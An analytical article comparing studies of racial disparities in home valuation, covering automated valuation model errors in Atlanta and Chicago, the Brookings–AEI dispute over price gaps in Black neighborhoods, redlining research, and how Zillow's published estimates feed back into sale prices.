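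A low appraisal sometimes helps a buyer negotiate a lower price. Earlier Fannie Mae research, cited by Williamson and Palim, found that even a small shortfall led to renegotiation more than half the time, and larger ones up to 80% of the time. But a low appraisal can also cost the buyer the loan. Jackson estimated that it raised the chance of denial by 3.9 percentage points for white applicants, 4.7 for Latino applicants and 5.6 for Black applicants, in a sample where lenders denied about 4% of all applications. Low appraisals would therefore harm Black buyers more even if they were equally common for every group, perhaps because Black buyers have less cash to cover a shortfall.

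An AVM could remove the kind of bias the Baltimore tests were designed to detect, since taking down the family photographs would not change its estimate. It does not offer the same protection against differences between neighborhoods, where the federal data show the largest gaps.

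## Atlanta, Memphis and Chicago: studies that reached opposite findings

The Urban Institute, a research organization in Washington, and Veros, a company that sells an AVM, have both tested whether models make larger errors in Black neighborhoods. Urban's researchers found that they do when errors are measured as a share of the home's price. Veros's economists found no evidence of racial bias in their company's model. Neither group found that models tend to undervalue homes in Black neighborhoods. They disagree about the size of the errors, whether the valuations are too high or too low.

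### Larger percentage errors in three cities

Urban published its first study, *How Automated Valuation Models Can Disproportionately Affect Majority-Black Neighborhoods*, in late December 2020, when the pandemic had made it attractive to value homes without visiting them. Michael Neal, Sarah Strochak, Linna Zhu and Caitlin Young compared AVM estimates with sale prices in the Atlanta, Memphis and Washington, D.C. metropolitan areas, and sorted the homes by whether their census tract was majority-Black or majority-white.

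Which neighborhoods had larger errors depended on how error was measured. Mortgage Professional America's *Exhaustive study yielded no racial or ethnic bias, officials assert* quotes Urban's summary, in which the researchers found no systematic undervaluation in majority-Black or majority-white neighborhoods. The average error in dollars, ignoring direction, was larger in majority-white tracts. As a share of the sale price, it was larger in majority-Black tracts, even after the researchers controlled for differences between the properties, neighborhood conditions and how often homes changed hands. Brown and Engler report that percentage errors were about twice as large in the majority-Black tracts and fluctuated more over time.

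Neal, Perry and Zhu, in *To Err Is Automated*, give figures for Atlanta alone. For single-family homes sold there in 2018, the AVM's estimates differed from the sale price by 31.1% in majority-Black neighborhoods and 12.5% in majority-white ones. On a $200,000 home, those errors would be $62,200 and $25,000. They are very large for a product that lenders rely on, and the seven vendors in Fitch's tests did much better. The Atlanta model may have been weaker than theirs, or the sample may have included many homes that a lender's model would have declined to value. If the figures are means, a few very large errors could also have raised them.

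### What a $15,000 error costs a borrower

In *Why Automated Home Valuation Technology Errors Disproportionately Affect Majority-Black Neighborhoods* (2021), Neal, Zhu and Young attributed the larger percentage errors in majority-Black neighborhoods of the same three cities to much lower sale prices there. In their example, which DS News reproduced, an AVM values one home at $100,000 and another at $400,000, and each sells for $15,000 more. They divided by the estimate to get errors of 15% and 4%. Dividing by the sale price gives 13% and 3.6%.

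A $15,000 error is 10% of the value of a $150,000 home and 5% of the value of a $300,000 home. The table uses these round numbers to show what happens to three kinds of borrower when a model values both homes $15,000 too low. The first is a buyer whose lender will finance 90% of the price or the valuation, whichever is lower. The second is an owner who wants a home equity loan, already owes 60% of the home's true value, and may borrow up to 80% of the valuation in total. The third is an owner who wants to refinance and owes 76% of the true value.

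| | $150,000 home | $300,000 home |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $135,000 | $285,000 |
| Signed error | −10% | −5% |
| Cash the buyer planned to bring | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Cash the buyer now needs | $28,500 | $43,500 |
| Home equity loan with an exact valuation | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Home equity loan with the low valuation | $18,000 | $48,000 |
| Refinanced loan as a share of the valuation | 84.4% | 80.0% |

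Both buyers need another $13,500 in cash, which nearly doubles the amount needed for the cheaper home and adds 45% for the other. Both owners seeking home equity loans can borrow $12,000 less, a reduction of 40% for the first and 20% for the second.

For owners who want to refinance, only the percentage error matters. If the lender caps loans at 80% of the valuation, the owner of the $300,000 home just qualifies and the owner of the $150,000 home does not, although the model's error was the same dollar amount for both.

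Lenders write many of their limits as ratios, so percentage error is the better measure for testing a lending model. Dollar error matters to a household that has to come up with the cash, but even then, $13,500 is probably harder to find for someone buying a $150,000 home than for someone buying a more expensive one.

Urban's finding could still be an effect of dividing errors by lower home prices, and the Atlanta figures give that explanation some support. Neal and colleagues estimated that prices there were 64.2% lower in majority-Black neighborhoods than in majority-white ones, other things equal. If the model's dollar errors had been the same everywhere, this price difference would have made its percentage errors 2.8 times as large in majority-Black neighborhoods. The actual ratio was 2.5.

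But a model's errors don't have to be the same number of dollars for cheap and expensive homes. A model that valued both equally well would be off by about half as much on a $150,000 home as on a $300,000 one. If it is off by $15,000 on both, it is worse at valuing the cheaper home, and the borrower bears the consequences shown in the table.

Cheap homes in white neighborhoods might have percentage errors just as large, so testing whether a neighborhood's race matters requires comparing homes that sold for the same price. Neal and colleagues did this for redlining. In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, graded neighborhoods for lending risk, partly by the race of their residents, and colored the lowest grade red on its maps. In Atlanta, 76.9% of the 2018 sales in areas with that grade were in majority-Black neighborhoods. The AVM's error was 5.7 percentage points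 larger in redlined areas than for homes with the same sale price elsewhere, or $8,453 on a home that sold for $148,296. Low prices therefore do not explain all of the extra error in those areas, but older houses in uneven repair might explain the rest.

### Controlling for the condition of the home

Repairs are one reason dollar errors might not shrink along with prices. A new roof costs about as much on a cheap house as on an expensive one of the same size. If a model's data don't show that the roof is failing, it will overvalue either house by perhaps $15,000, which is a much larger percentage of the cheap house's price.

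*Revisiting Automated Valuation Model Disparities in Majority-Black Neighborhoods* (Zhu, Neal and Young, 2022) tested whether the condition of homes explained the earlier gap in errors. The test covered Atlanta and Memphis, according to National Mortgage News' *Two reports present very different pictures of appraisal bias*. Urban's researchers combined census data and property records with data from Cape Analytics, a company that rates the condition of properties from aerial images, so that they could compare errors between homes in similar condition in Black and white neighborhoods. If condition explained the earlier gap, the gap should have disappeared in this comparison.

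The error rate was still as much as 5 percentage points higher in majority-Black areas, or $7,500 on a $150,000 home. The researchers also found that machine learning was making the models more accurate but not removing the disparity.

*A Response to the Recommendations of the PAVE Working Group* (Pinto and Peter, 2022) puts the gap at 3.5 points for homes with the same characteristics. This is consistent with the 5-point figure if that was the largest of several estimates. Pinto and Peter, whose AEI study of refinance appraisals found little bias, argue that the test left out factors that might explain some or all of the difference.

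Pinto and Peter's best objection is that the condition ratings covered only the outside of the house. They report that exterior and interior ratings can be quite different. They also looked into 20 Chicago properties with high tax assessments relative to their sale prices. Of the detached houses, 80% had something abnormal, which in some cases could be seen only in online photographs and listings. Twenty properties picked because their valuations looked wrong can't show how much of the gap between neighborhoods comes from interiors. But if more houses in Black neighborhoods look fine from the air and need work inside, a model will make larger errors there even among houses with the same exterior rating.

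Pinto and Peter's other explanation is that first-time buyers are more common in tracts with fewer white residents. They say these buyers overpay by about 1% and more often receive seller concessions, which can be worth up to 3% of the price. Both would raise sale prices relative to the model's valuations, so the model would seem to undervalue the homes. However, Urban's first study found no systematic undervaluation, and the disputed gap is in absolute errors, which a small shift in prices hardly changes. If a model's errors on two homes are +20% and −20%, and overpayment lowers both by 3 points, they become +17% and −23%, and the mean absolute error is still 20%.

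The 2022 test therefore makes it less likely that visible disrepair explains the whole gap in Atlanta and Memphis. It does not show whether the rest comes from the homes' interiors, thin or uneven sales data, or the way the models handle location.

### Veros tests its own model

In June 2022, a month after Urban's second test, Veros announced that AVMs could be "the solution needed to identify potential racial bias in home appraisals". Veros has an interest in that conclusion because it sells its AVM, VeroVALUE, to lenders and designed the portal they use to submit appraisals to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The company's chief executive later sent the underlying study to the federal agencies drafting the AVM rule and proposed the study's method as a "solid baseline approach" for testing models for discrimination (Bozorgi 2023).

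The study is still useful because its authors, Veros economists Reena Agrawal and Eric Fox, published their regression results, including some that fit poorly with the headline. They used December 2021 sales in 50 Chicago ZIP codes, of which 15 were majority Black, 18 majority white and 7 majority Latino. They compared each sale price with VeroVALUE's valuation immediately before the sale. For each ZIP code, they calculated the median absolute error and the shares of homes that the model undervalued and overvalued by at least 15%.

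The median absolute errors were small, ranging from 1.71% to 3.96% across ZIP codes, with half below 2.38%. Agrawal and Fox tested whether the errors varied with the Black, Latino and Asian shares of residents, controlling for the age and size of homes, vacancies and the share of homes sold that year. They estimated that an entirely Black ZIP code would have a median error just 0.03 percentage points lower than an otherwise similar white one.

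Agrawal and Fox also found no significant link between race and large undervaluations. In a typical ZIP code, the model undervalued about 2.5% of homes by 15% or more. The city's highest rate was 11.6%, in 60614, where 79% of residents were white and 4% were Black. When they dropped 60614 from their regression of this rate on the white share of residents, the slope fell by about three quarters. They report no similar check for the Black share, where including 60614 would make large undervaluations look less common in Black areas relative to white ones.

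The overvaluation results are harder to reconcile with a finding of no bias. Overvaluation falls as the white share of residents rises and increases with the Black share, but Agrawal and Fox state in their summary only that it does not increase with the white share. If there were no link, slopes this steep would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. The regression line predicts large overvaluations for 5.7% of homes in a ZIP code with no Black residents, 7.1% where half the residents are Black, and about 8.4% in the most heavily Black ZIP code, where the share is 95%.

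Agrawal and Fox call these changes small. The increase is fewer than three homes in a hundred, but that is nearly half again the rate in areas with no Black residents. They looked at overvaluation because inflated values in white areas might add unfairly to white wealth. By that reasoning, overvaluing homes in Black areas is no concern, but it can harm buyers who overpay and owners who borrow more than their homes will sell for.

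Adding the slopes for undervaluation and overvaluation gives the trend in large errors of either kind. The share of homes that the model misvalues by at least 15% rises by 2.3 percentage points from a ZIP code with no Black residents to one that is entirely Black. The published results aren't enough to tell whether this combined rise is statistically significant, but it is in the same direction as Urban's finding.

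Veros (2022) then extended the count of large errors to Atlanta, Houston, Los Angeles and Philadelphia. It reported that in all five cities, the share of homes undervalued by more than 15% had no correlation with the Black or Latino share of a neighborhood. The researchers had also planned to count overvaluations, but the company's announcement contains no figures for them. The undervaluation result for Atlanta agrees with Urban's.

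HouseCanary, a competing vendor, had also tested its own AVM and reported no evidence of racial bias. According to National Mortgage Professional's *HouseCanary* (2021), the company found that its values tended to become "more favorable to homeowners" as a tract's minority share increased. This presumably means they rose relative to sale prices, as Veros's did in Chicago. HouseCanary later published a rebuttal of Urban's research. Brown and Engler acknowledge that it identified some shortcomings, but they consider Urban's reports the best public analyses of the subject.

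Agrawal and Fox also published a study of redlining in 2023. They compared VeroVALUE's valuations on either side of four boundaries in Los Angeles County between redlined areas and better-graded ones. Homes in the redlined areas were typically smaller, on smaller lots, and had lower values, but valuations on the two sides were comparable after Agrawal and Fox controlled for physical attributes. This is some evidence that the model does not value a house lower because it is in a formerly redlined area. It does not necessarily contradict the Atlanta result, which came from comparing valuations with sale prices. A model can give similar values to similar houses on both sides of a boundary and still be much less accurate on one side.

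### Why the findings differ

Urban and Veros used different models, cities, areas and error measures, so any of these could account for the disagreement.

| | Urban Institute | Veros, Chicago study |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Not named in the 2022 test | VeroVALUE |
| Places | Atlanta, Memphis and Washington, then Atlanta and Memphis | Chicago |
| Areas compared | Majority-Black and majority-white neighborhoods (census tracts in 2020) | 50 ZIP codes, by share of each group |
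| Main measure | Absolute error as a share of the sale price | Median absolute error; share of homes missed by 15% or more |
| Controls | Property differences, neighborhood conditions and turnover; exterior condition in 2022 | Age and size of homes, vacancies and turnover, for the median error only |

Agrawal told National Mortgage News that the choice of model could explain the different results, and the size of the errors supports that. The Atlanta model was off by 12.5% even in majority-white neighborhoods, while VeroVALUE's median error in Chicago was around 2.4%. Bozorgi also warned regulators that a machine-learning model could pick up bias from proxies without its developer's knowledge. Finding no racial bias in one vendor's model is therefore only weak evidence that another vendor's model has none.

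VeroVALUE's errors may also be small because of which homes it values. It combines several models, and when their estimates differ widely, it either returns no value or attaches a low confidence score. If the homes it returns no value for are more common in Black neighborhoods, leaving them out of the test makes its errors look more racially even than they are, and the owners of those homes may get no automated valuation.

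The timing of the valuations is probably more important. VeroVALUE uses listing databases that it refreshes daily, and most homes would already have been listed just before they sold. Pinto and Peter point out that some AVMs "snap to a list price". A model that does this can come very close to the sale price even if it isn't very good at valuing homes. VeroVALUE's median error is close to Zillow's error for listed homes and far below Zillow's error for unlisted homes. If asking prices did help VeroVALUE, its Chicago results are a poor guide to how it performs on refinancings and home equity loans.

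Medians can also hide a gap. Suppose a model's estimates are off by 3% for four of every five homes in a Black tract and by 40% for the fifth, perhaps because it needs major repairs. The median absolute error is 3%, the same as in a white tract where every estimate is off by 3%, but the Black tract's mean is 10.4%. If Urban's figures are means, both sides could be right about the same city.

Averaging over ZIP codes adds to the problem. A Chicago ZIP code has roughly 50,000 residents, enough for about a dozen census tracts, which may differ greatly in racial composition. In the invented city below, the model's estimates are off by 3% for every home in the white tracts, which are 10% Black, and by 8% for every home in the Black tracts, which are 90% Black. Each ZIP code has 100 sales, spread in proportion to population.

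| Invented ZIP code | Sales in white tracts | Sales in Black tracts | Black share of residents | Mean absolute error | Median absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 100 | 0 | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| Central | 60 | 40 | 42% | 5% | 3% |

The gap between Black and white tracts is 5 points, but the ZIP code means differ by only 2 points. The ZIP code medians are the same because more than half of Central's sales are in white tracts. A tester with only those medians would conclude that the model is equally accurate everywhere.

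If this city had a third ZIP code made up only of Black tracts, its median error would be 8% and the gap would be obvious. Chicago is segregated enough to have ZIP codes close to that. Averaging could have made a racial gap look smaller in Agrawal and Fox's test, but it could hardly have hidden a 5-point gap in typical errors. HouseCanary also reported no bias when it used tracts, so the choice of area is probably a minor reason for the disagreement.

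Statistical power, the chance that a test will detect a gap of a given size, is not the main reason either. Fifty ZIP codes is a small sample, and Agrawal and Fox give no margins of error, but readers can work out rough ones from the paper's estimates and p-values (a p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real link). The margin for the difference between an entirely Black ZIP code and an entirely white one is about half a percentage point either way, so a gap of several points in median errors would have shown up clearly.

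The results for Latino neighborhoods are less certain. The best estimate is a median error 0.35 percentage points higher in an entirely Latino ZIP code than in an entirely white one, but the data are consistent with a difference of up to about 1 point. Since the typical error is 2.4%, a 1-point difference would make the model around 40% less accurate in Latino areas, and Agrawal and Fox might still have found no significant link. Their undervaluation test could similarly have missed an increase of up to about 0.9 points in Black areas, compared with a typical undervaluation rate of 2.5%.

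The controls are a bigger weakness. Of the variables Agrawal and Fox included, only the share of homes sold during the year significantly predicted the median error. The error would be about 0.9 points lower in the ZIP code with the highest share than in the one with the lowest. If a smaller share of homes sells in Black ZIP codes, controlling for sales removes the part of the racial gap that comes from that difference.

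Controlling for turnover can help show whether race matters once the model has equally good data. It doesn't support Agrawal and Fox's broader claim that VeroVALUE is "no less accurate in minority communities", because a borrower in a neighborhood with few sales gets a less accurate valuation whatever the reason. Urban controlled for turnover too, but it also compared the errors without controls, which better reflects the valuations borrowers actually receive.

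The difference in period may also matter. Agrawal and Fox tested a single month in a sellers' market with steep price gains and planned to repeat the work under other conditions, while the published Atlanta figures are for 2018. Veros has already run its model on Atlanta sales, so it could settle much of the dispute by publishing the mean and median absolute errors for each tract there, along with the number of homes it declined to value.

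## Whether sale prices are a fair benchmark

Urban and Veros disagree about how far valuations are from sale prices, but both treat the sale price as the correct value. Suppose two identical houses have equally good schools and commutes, but one sells for $300,000 and the other for $240,000 because many buyers avoid the second house's neighborhood, where most residents are Black. A model that predicts both prices exactly passes every test described so far. Its valuations still repeat the 20% gap, and the owner of the cheaper house can borrow less against that house.

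A model that gave both houses the same value would do worse on these tests. If that value were $270,000, the model's signed errors would be −10% in the white neighborhood and +12.5% in the Black one, and a tester would report that it undervalues homes in white neighborhoods.

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, has published several studies of whether buyers pay less for similar homes in Black neighborhoods. Its *Biased appraisals and the devaluation of housing in Black neighborhoods* describes an experiment in which researchers showed people hypothetical homes and randomly varied the racial makeup of the neighborhood, holding crime and school quality constant. White buyers were about 60% less likely to choose a home in a Black or Latino neighborhood than in a white one. This is good evidence that some white buyers avoid these neighborhoods, but it doesn't measure the effect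 on prices, which may be small if enough other people want to live there.

The valuation can also influence the sale price used to test it. If the seller cuts the price to match a low valuation, a tester who compares the valuation with the final price will find no error. Brookings' *How racial bias in appraisals affects the devaluation of homes* adds that sellers who expect a low appraisal may accept a lower contract price from the start. Estimates on property websites might affect prices in a similar way.

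### What Brookings found

In 2018 Andre Perry, Jonathan Rothwell and David Harshbarger of Brookings found that median home values were 55% lower in majority-Black census tracts than in white ones. Much of that difference came from the homes and their surroundings. After the researchers controlled for 23 characteristics of each tract, the gap was 23%, or about $48,000 per home.

Eight of the controls describe the housing, including the median number of rooms, the median year of construction and the share of detached houses. The rest describe the neighborhood, including school test scores, commuting times, walkability, the number of restaurants and the share of households headed by single mothers. The only control that measures the condition of the homes is whether their kitchens are complete. Brookings says it also accounted for crime, but crime is not among the 23 controls listed in *Faulty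 Evidence and Misdiagnosed Solutions* (Peter 2022), congressional testimony that includes AEI's critique of the study.

Brookings repeated the analysis in 2022 with data from 2016 to 2020. The gap was 23% when it used owners' estimates of their homes' value, which the Census Bureau collects, and 21% when it used sale prices per square foot. These figures compare a tract that is 50% Black with one that has no Black residents. When Brookings compared all majority-Black tracts with tracts less than 1% Black, the gap was 32%. It found no such gap for majority-Latino neighborhoods, and prices were 6% higher in majority-Asian ones.

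Appraisals explained little of the gap. When Brookings added the share of homes appraised below the contract price to its regression, the gap shrank by 9% to 14%. A second method attributed 15% to 19% of it to appraisals. These estimates amount to roughly 2 to 4 percentage points of a 21% to 23% gap. They assume that low appraisals reduce prices, rather than just being more common where prices are low. Brookings concludes that homes in Black neighborhoods would still be valued about 20% lower without any appraisal bias. If so, replacing appraisers with a perfectly accurate AVM would leave most of the gap.

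Brookings also estimates that the median appraisal in majority-Black tracts is 15% lower than sale prices would predict, which seems to give appraisers a much larger role. But the same study found that 87% of homes there appraise at or above their contract price, so typical appraisals can't be 15% below the prices of those homes. The two medians cover different sets of homes, because the appraisals came from loans sent to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, while the prices came from Redfin, a national brokerage.

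### AEI's critique and the Brookings reply

Pinto and Peter argued that Brookings had mistaken differences in residents' finances for racial bias. Brookings gave them its 2018 data and code, and they added two variables to the original 23. One was the average credit score of a neighborhood's residents, from the credit bureau Equifax. The other was the share of home loans that went to one borrower rather than two or more. The table shows the gap that remained.

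| Controls | Zillow asking prices per square foot | Owners' estimates in census data |
|---|---|---|
| Original 23 | −21.8% | −22.3% |
| Original 23 and credit scores | −5.1% | −12.8% |
| Original 23 and single-borrower share | −14.6% | −13.7% |
| Original 23 and both additions | −1.9% | −7.6% |
| All of these and income, in middle-income tracts only | Not given | −3.8% |

The gaps of 1.9% and 3.8% are not statistically different from zero. Peter also told Congress that a more local version of the credit score eliminated the gap by itself. That result needs more caution because it appears in the testimony as both 0.3% and −0.3%, with the same confidence interval as the −5.1% estimate. The scores also date from 2021, several years after the home values they are supposed to explain.

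Income mattered less than credit. Pinto and Peter had first argued that homes in Black neighborhoods are cheaper because residents can't afford to pay more. Brookings replied that people from other neighborhoods can buy there too, and that adding income and education to its regression reduced the gap only from 23% to 22%. It also objected that AEI had discarded rich and poor neighborhoods to get a smaller figure.

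There was a sensible reason to discard them, since many tracts in one group have no close match in the other. The typical majority-Black tract has an income of 58% of the metropolitan median, compared with 121% for the typical tract with almost no Black residents. But among middle-income tracts, AEI's gap was still 15.8% after controlling for income and the original 23 variables.

Brookings called the added credit score variable opaque and said it could not rule out that Equifax used a neighborhood's Black share to calculate it. That seems unlikely, since the measure is an average of individuals' scores. Brookings also called the added single-borrower share a proxy for race, because 70% of approved Black mortgage applicants have no co-applicant, compared with 50% of white ones. Pinto and Peter answered, more convincingly, that this variable has about the same correlation with the Black share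 of residents (0.57) as the share of households headed by single mothers (0.58), which Brookings itself had included.

Brookings also argued that including several closely related variables weakens the estimated effect of each. This overlap makes the estimates less precise but doesn't systematically push them toward zero.

When Brookings tried other measures of residents' finances, its estimates of the gap ranged from 15% to 29%. An algorithm that selects the most useful controls produced estimates as low as 13%. Pinto and Peter reasonably took the lower figures as confirmation that the original study had left out relevant variables. But Brookings did not have the credit scores, which made by far the largest difference to the gap in asking prices, the original study's preferred measure. The dispute over the size of the gap is therefore largely about whether to control for credit.

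Pinto and Peter tried to show that the 23 controls were inadequate by looking at 465 tracts where at least 97.5% of residents were white. After applying the same controls, they found that homes cost 28.6% less where the average credit score was 675 than where it was 750. Racial bias against residents can hardly explain that difference. Brookings replied that a price gap linked to finances in white areas doesn't rule out one linked to race elsewhere. The test shows that the controls miss important differences between neighborhoods, so not all of the 23% gap can safely be called bias, but it can't show that none of it is.

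AEI also argued that if identical homes really cost 23% less in Black neighborhoods, Black buyers should be buying there in large numbers. In 2019, only 23% of Black buyers with incomes between 60% and 120% of the area median bought in majority-Black tracts, as did 13% of those with higher incomes. This suggests that buyers see real differences between the neighborhoods. However, those differences could include slower expected price growth or poorer public services, and discrimination may have contributed to both.

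### When a control is itself a result of discrimination

Pinto and Peter use neighbors' credit scores as a proxy for things that make a house better or worse to live in but are hard to measure, such as deferred maintenance, noise, views and closeness to water. They give the example of Jacksonville, Florida, where Brookings found a gap of 47%. About 80% of the tracts there with almost no Black residents are at or near the water, while the majority-Black tracts are mostly in the inner city.

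But discrimination may also have lowered the credit scores. Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2017) compared areas on either side of the boundaries on the federal redlining maps of the 1930s and found that credit scores are still lower on the lower-graded side. Pinto and Peter defend the score by citing a Federal Reserve report that found credit-history data did not serve as a substitute for race. Yet across neighborhoods, the average score has a correlation of −0.67 with the Black share of residents, the strongest correlation among the seven variables they list. A formula that never uses race can still produce very different averages in Black and white neighborhoods, just as an AVM can.

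Suppose the houses that sold for $300,000 and $240,000 are in neighborhoods with average credit scores of 720 and 660, and that among white neighborhoods a 60-point difference goes with a $50,000 difference in price. A regression that controls for credit will attribute $50,000 of the gap to credit and only $10,000, about 3% of the higher price, to race. But if scores are lower in the second neighborhood because banks refused to lend there for decades, discrimination caused the other $50,000 too, even if today's buyers have nothing against the neighborhood.

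Because it controls for credit, the 3% figure estimates how much less buyers pay in a Black neighborhood than in a white one whose residents have similar credit, not how much past and present discrimination together have lowered prices. Without that control, though, the estimate for race would include the effects of any disrepair or lack of amenities that the other controls miss.

Brookings controls for school test scores, home ownership rates and the age of the housing, all of which may partly result from past discrimination. Its 23% estimate could therefore understate the total effect of discrimination, though it probably overstates how much less today's buyers pay because of race. Pinto and Peter accept that residents' lower socio-economic status "certainly reflects a legacy of past racism", but they deny that changing how homes are valued is the remedy.

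### How much redlining still affects prices

The Home Owners' Loan Corporation's redlining maps, which graded neighborhoods from A to D, offer a direct way to study past discrimination. But neighborhoods with low grades were already different before anyone drew the maps. To account for this, *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC “Redlining” Maps* (Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, 2021) compares the boundaries between grades with similar boundaries elsewhere that had shown the same earlier trends. Across 149 cities, it estimates that the maps explained about 40% of the gap in house values between D and C neighborhoods from 1950 to 1980. Many of the effects weakened after 1970.

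The agency mapped only cities with more than 40,000 residents. In *Mapping Out Institutional Discrimination*, Hynsjö and Perdoni (2024) trained a machine-learning model to predict the grades that neighborhoods in smaller cities would have received, then compared those neighborhoods with ones that had been graded. They found that the maps had reduced property values in D and C areas by 1940 and that the reduction lasted until the early 1980s. They could not detect an effect in today's cities.

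Simple comparisons across the boundaries can overstate the maps' effects. In *The Impact of 1930s Maps of Mortgage Risk on Modern Home Ownership*, Cragun and Barnett (2025) found that people on the lower-graded side in Birmingham, Alabama, were less likely to own their homes in 2010, but this was already true in 1940. They treat 1940 as too early for the maps to have had much effect. Hynsjö and Perdoni's results suggest it was not too early, so the maps may have caused some of the 1940 difference. Cragun and Barnett also studied home ownership rather than prices, which could have changed differently.

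Redlining went well beyond the Home Owners' Loan Corporation's maps, however. *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (Fishback, Rose and colleagues, 2021) found that the Federal Housing Administration did not insure mortgages in the low-income urban neighborhoods where most urban Black Americans lived. It also found that this practice began before the corporation drew its maps and changed little afterward. If the agency excluded Black neighborhoods in mapped and unmapped cities alike, comparing the two groups of cities would not reveal the damage from that exclusion.

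### Atlanta's price gaps are not model errors

Neal, Perry and Zhu estimate both price gaps and AVM errors in Atlanta, so their results are easy to misread. They associate historical redlining with a 49.3% "undervaluation" of homes. This figure, like the 64.2% gap between majority-Black and majority-white neighborhoods, describes what buyers pay.

The researchers estimate that a home selling for $148,296 in a redlined area would sell for about $292,500 if the area had not been redlined. The 49.3% figure is the gap between those two sale prices, so it doesn't mean that the AVM valued a $148,296 home at about $75,000. The AVM's additional error in redlined areas is the 5.7 percentage points reported earlier. That error can be in either direction, so it doesn't show that the AVM values these homes below their sale prices. Neal and colleagues found the largest average error, 43.1%, in majority-Black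 neighborhoods that had been redlined.

The 64.2% gap estimated for Atlanta, which is meant to hold other factors constant, is larger than the 55% gap Brookings found nationally without any controls. Atlanta may be more unequal than the country, but the estimate probably also includes differences between homes and neighborhoods that the regression did not account for. Evidence from other cities also makes it unlikely that the maps themselves still cut prices in half.

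### Predicting prices, matching similar homes or correcting for the past

Whether a sale price is a fair benchmark depends on what the model is for. Its purpose could be to predict the market price, to give similar homes the same value wherever they are, or to estimate what a home would be worth if past discrimination had never happened. The table shows what each aim would mean for the two identical houses and for a third house, which sells for $200,000. The third house is also in the avoided neighborhood, but past discrimination has left it with a bad roof and a worse school nearby.

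| House | Market price | Value matched to similar homes | Value corrected for the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| White neighborhood | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Avoided neighborhood, identical house | $240,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Avoided neighborhood, worse school and roof | $200,000 | $250,000 | $300,000 |

Matching removes the 20% discount that comes from buyers avoiding the neighborhood but keeps the lower value that comes from the school and the roof, while correction removes both. The table uses the price in the white neighborhood as the standard, but other standards are possible. Brookings argues that homes in neighborhoods without Black residents are overvalued relative to those in Black neighborhoods, so the right figure might be between the two neighborhoods' prices.

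The case for predicting the market price is that a lender can recover only what a buyer will pay, and a buyer needs to know if a house costs more than others would pay for it. The prediction can also be checked when the house sells, but no sale will reveal what the house would have been worth without discrimination.

Valuations above the market price could lead to overlending. Suppose a lender values the $240,000 house at $300,000 and lets the owner borrow up to 80% of that. The owner can then borrow $240,000, the full market price. If selling costs 6%, an owner who borrowed that much and has to sell ends up $14,400 short. The risk is mainly in refinancing and home equity loans, since a lender financing a purchase normally uses the contract price if it is lower than the valuation.

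Peter cites research by Kermani and Wong that attributes about 40% of the Black-white gap in housing wealth at retirement to differences in distressed sales. Peter also warns that adjusting valuations for race would make homes less affordable and transfer wealth from first-time buyers to existing owners. That would happen only if the higher valuations raised prices, in which case many of the buyers paying more might well be Black.

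The case for matching is that an owner shouldn't have less access to credit because other people don't want to live nearby. But a developer would need to know how much of the price difference comes from that reluctance, and estimates from the same data vary widely. With the original Brookings controls, the gap is 21.8%, and a model would have to value the $240,000 house at about $307,000 to undo it. With AEI's two added controls, the gap is 1.9% and the value would be about $245,000.

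Matching is more practical for testing a model than for setting loan amounts. Veros's study of Los Angeles used it to compare valuations of physically similar homes on either side of old redlining boundaries. Unlike a comparison with sale prices, this test could have found a gap even if every valuation matched the market. But a gap would not by itself show that the model was at fault, because it might have correctly predicted that buyers would pay less on one side.

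Supporters of correction want valuation to help reverse the effects of redlining. Brown and Engler recommend "employing new forms of AVMs to counter historic redlining", and Neal and colleagues question whether homes should be valued from recent sales at all. Their strongest point is that low values perpetuate themselves. An owner who can't borrow enough against a low-valued house to replace its roof will sell it for less, and that sale lowers the valuations of nearby houses.

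A higher valuation would let that owner borrow more, but they would still have to repay the loan. Neal and colleagues also recommend easier access to renovation loans and direct investment in small businesses in formerly redlined areas. If these measures made buyers willing to pay more for homes, valuations from a model that predicts market prices would rise too, and owners could borrow more without owing more than their homes would sell for.

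## Zillow's published estimates and their effect on prices

Before setting an asking price, a homeowner can see Zillow's estimate of the home's value, called the Zestimate. Buyers see it too, directly below the asking price. If the seller or buyer relies on it, an error in the estimate changes the sale price, which testers use to check the estimate for errors. Zillow then uses that sale to value other homes.

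### How much sellers and buyers rely on the estimate

It is hard to show that estimates influence prices, because whatever makes a house valuable tends to raise both. *Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2022) addresses this problem by using changes to Zillow's algorithm. Fu, Jin and Liu recorded Zillow's pages for about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. Zillow updated the algorithm in April, June and October 2019, and the estimates for most homes changed abruptly even though the homes had not. The researchers checked whether asking prices rose for the kinds of homes whose estimates had gone up.

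A 1% higher Zestimate before listing led to a 0.73% higher asking price, or 0.58% higher for homes listed within about a month of an update.

Buyers responded less, with a 1% higher Zestimate raising the sale price by 0.08% at a given asking price. That figure comes from only 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh. Without the June update, it falls to 0.05% and is not statistically different from zero.

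The full effect on the sale price also depends on whether asking less for a house makes it sell for less, which the study did not establish. The study's estimates imply that a 1% higher Zestimate raises the sale price by about 0.1% if the asking price makes no difference, and by about 0.75% if the sale price follows the asking price almost completely.

### One house, sold twice

Suppose a house would sell for $300,000 if Zillow published nothing, but its Zestimate is $270,000. If the 0.73% figure holds, the owner asks about $278,000 instead of $300,000. Zillow then raises its estimate to match the asking price. Some buyers recognize a bargain and bid more, but their bids close only half the gap between the asking price and $300,000, so the house sells for $289,000.

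A few years later the new owner sells, in a market where prices have not changed. Zillow now values the house at its last sale price, and everyone behaves as before.

| | First sale | Resale |
|---|---|---|
| Zestimate before listing | $270,000 | $289,000 |
| Asking price, and Zestimate after listing | $278,000 | $291,900 |
| Sale price | $289,000 | $296,000 |
| True error of the estimate before listing, against $300,000 | −10.0% | −3.7% |
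| Error a tester measures, using the estimate before listing | −6.6% | −2.4% |
| Error a tester measures, using the estimate after listing | −3.8% | −1.4% |

The low estimate cost the first seller $11,000. The lower sale price was closer to the estimate, which made the estimate look more accurate.

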